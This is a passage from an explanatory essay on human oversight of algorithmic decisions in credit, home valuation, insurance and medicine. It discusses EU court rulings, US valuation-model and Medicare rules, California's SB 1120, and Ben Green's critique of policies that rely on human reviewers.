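European data protection authorities have said that a company cannot avoid the restriction by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, quotes their guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". He finds that official descriptions of meaningful oversight require the reviewer to have the competence and authority to disagree, to understand how the system works, and to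 consider all the relevant information.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided a case in which a lender refused someone a loan after they received a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA said that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan, so it remains one even if a loan officer signs off at the end.

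The ruling makes it matter how much reviewers rely on a score, but the rate at which they agree with it is a poor measure of this. Green points out that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement with the software as a sign that the decision is really automated. If a model is right about 95 applicants in 100, an ideal reviewer agrees with it 95 times. A reviewer who overrides it 20 times looks more independent, but at least 15 of those overrides must be wrong. A regulator would learn more by checking which decisions the reviewer changed and how those cases turned out.

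In February 2025, the court held that a rejected customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused the customer a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to say to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result, which is a form of counterfactual explanation. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

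This explanation is for the person affected, who is often the best person to spot a wrong input. A customer who learns that a bill recorded as unpaid lowered their score can show that they paid it. They can't learn from the explanation whether the score is well calibrated or is unfair to their neighborhood.

### Testing the valuation model itself

US regulators put the main check on automated home valuations with the organization. Since October 1, 2025, lenders that use AVMs in mortgage decisions have had to maintain policies and control systems that meet five standards, set out in the Federal Register. The systems must be designed to:

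- give the lender good reason to be confident in the estimates
- guard against tampering with the data
- try to prevent conflicts of interest
- include tests and reviews of randomly chosen samples
- keep the models within the laws against discrimination.

Congress wrote the first four into the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the agencies added the fifth. According to Mayer Brown's *Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025), lenders already had to obey nondiscrimination laws but now also need specific procedures to make sure their AVMs comply. "Control systems" include audits, risk reviews and a lender's information systems for measuring performance.

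Random sampling can find errors that no reviewer could see in one house. Suppose an AVM's provider says that two sales in three will fall within 10% of the estimate, but only half do. By the same formula as for the sepsis score, with the same 5% and 80% conventions, the lender needs about

n = [1.96 × √(0.667 × 0.333) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5)]² / (0.667 − 0.5)² ≈ 65

sales to detect the problem. To check for it separately in two neighborhoods, the lender would need about 65 in each. The sample has to be random because the homes that reach an analyst are unusual. At CMG Home Loans, for example, they are the ones with high stated uncertainty.

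The rule leaves the details to each lender, specifying no sample size, acceptable error or method for testing discrimination. The agencies have declined to issue further guidance. They argue that a small credit union and a large bank need different controls, and that methods should be able to change with the technology. That is reasonable, but it means a lender could nominally meet the testing standard with a sample too small to detect much.

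The rule does not directly cover the companies that build AVMs. Some lenders objected that they have no control over how the models work. The agencies answered that the statute covers lenders and companies that issue mortgage-backed securities, and that both can get help from their vendors. Some commenters wanted an independent body to test AVMs. The agencies agreed that this could be useful but did not require it. The rule also excludes estimates that a website shows to home sellers, because those are not credit decisions.

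The rule does not apply when a licensed or certified appraiser uses an AVM in developing an appraisal, because professional standards already require the appraiser to reach a value that can be supported without the model. This exemption is reasonable if appraisers form independent opinions. But the pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* moved about halfway to a system's figure after recording their own, and appraisers who see an AVM's estimate first may be influenced too. A lender could test this by comparing appraisals by appraisers who have and haven't seen the estimate.

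### Who may refuse care

Rules for US health insurers specify who must make a decision and what that person must consider. In Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public insurance program for older people, federal rules require a physician or another suitable professional to review a refusal based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The reviewer must have expertise in the relevant field of medicine.

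In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare clarified that an insurer may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need nursing care, but may not end the care based on that prediction alone. Someone has to reassess the patient's condition first. An insurer that used nH Predict's forecasts as families allege would have broken this requirement.

Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only licensed physicians and other competent licensed professionals may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. They must consider the patient's history and circumstances and the treating provider's recommendation. Software used in these decisions may not rely only on data about groups of patients. Insurers must periodically review the software's performance and outcomes, and the state can inspect it.

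These rules address the problem of reviewers signing refusals without examining the cases, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did in batches. But neither rule sets a minimum time for a review or requires insurers to report how often reviewers reverse a wrong refusal. To enforce the rules, a regulator would need the insurer's time logs and a sample of refusals for independent doctors to examine, including refusals that no patient appealed.

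### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green thinks that policies requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. He studied 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on governments' use of algorithms, and notes that much of his analysis also applies outside government. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasized human discretion, and seven called for meaningful human input. He argues that all three approaches fail because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. In his view, officials also approve systems they would otherwise have rejected, because they believe a person will catch the mistakes.

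Green's main example is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, *State v. Loomis*. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it has to be good enough to justify those changes. He thinks the court should have examined the score's quality, and whether it belonged in sentencing at all, instead of relying on judges to make up for its faults.

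Reviewers can also take the blame for their superiors' decisions. Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false match by facial recognition software. The police chief blamed careless investigators, and the department disciplined two officers. Yet the chief himself had said the software was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators should have checked the match more carefully, but Green holds the people who bought and approved such a system more responsible than those who used it.

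Green proposes that a government agency should have to justify an algorithm before using it. Some uses should be banned, no matter how accurate the software is. For the rest, the agency should ask how much the decision depends on individual discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If people will work with the algorithm, researchers should test how well they perform together, first with lay people and then with the professionals who will use it. The agency would publish the results, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the system. The agency would then monitor how staff used it. Until evidence shows otherwise, Green would assume that human oversight does not work.

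Green's claim about the evidence is too sweeping. People who saw photographs improved on a house-price model, and lenders with a slider improved on a model's credit limits. Green himself cites a study in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But his proposal doesn't depend on review always failing. If reviewers help in some settings and do harm in others, an organization needs to find out which kind it has. None of the policies he studied required anyone to test people and software together before use.

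Green's proposal has practical limits. Testing people and software together before adoption would not reveal a problem like the one reported at Zillow, where software raised prices after analysts had set them. Monitoring after adoption could reveal it. Public approval suits a city agency better than a private lender. For lenders, the AVM rule comes closest to Green's approach, but it requires them to test the model, not the people who review its output.

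Liu and Liu suggest something similar for hospitals. They would link the authority given to clinical software to evidence from where it is used, and suspend or reduce that authority if the conditions for safe use no longer hold. They acknowledge that others still have to test whether this is workable and how it affects care.

### What a person can still contribute

Someone can accept most of Green's criticism and still want a person involved, because a person can use facts outside the record. Green replies that if an algorithm omits something important, the developers should add it or the agency should stop using the algorithm. That works for a missing bathroom count but is much less practical for a daughter's remark that her father has been confused since breakfast, because nobody can list in advance every fact that might matter. Green accepts a related point when he says decisions requiring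 a lot of discretion should remain mainly human.

A human reviewer can also hear an objection. A rejected borrower may want to explain that a debt belonged to a former spouse, but software that accepts only certain inputs can't consider that explanation. Being heard may matter to the borrower even if the answer stays the same, and Green cites research in which people found it dehumanizing to be judged by an algorithm. But he also notes that a right to human review puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, and many lack the time or knowledge to use it. The very low appeal rate alleged in the nH Predict lawsuit is consistent with this.

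The last argument is that a person can be held to account, whereas software can't lose a license or be questioned in court. According to Ashoo, the national federation of US medical boards took this position in April 2024, when it declared that "the physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should answer for any harm. The federation recognized that physicians may be unable to explain exactly how a complex system reached its recommendation, but said they must still interpret it and justify what they do with it.

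This gives doctors a strong reason to read recommendations before approving them, and it tells an injured patient whom to ask for an explanation. It also fits how medicine treats laboratory tests, which doctors use without being able to rebuild the machine. But doctors can rely on these tests partly because other people regularly check the equipment. Without similar checks on a sepsis model, doctors would be held responsible for errors that nobody could have seen at the bedside.

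The conditions that Sterz and colleagues propose suggest a fairer division of responsibility. A doctor who ignores a patient's obvious symptoms because the score is low had the knowledge and power to act, and should answer for that. If the score is badly calibrated for the whole hospital, those who chose the model, set the alert threshold and had access to the outcomes are responsible. Medical boards can't impose that responsibility because they license doctors, not hospitals or software companies. It has to come from other rules, such as the FDA's regulation of sepsis alerts as devices, or from hospitals' contracts to buy the software.
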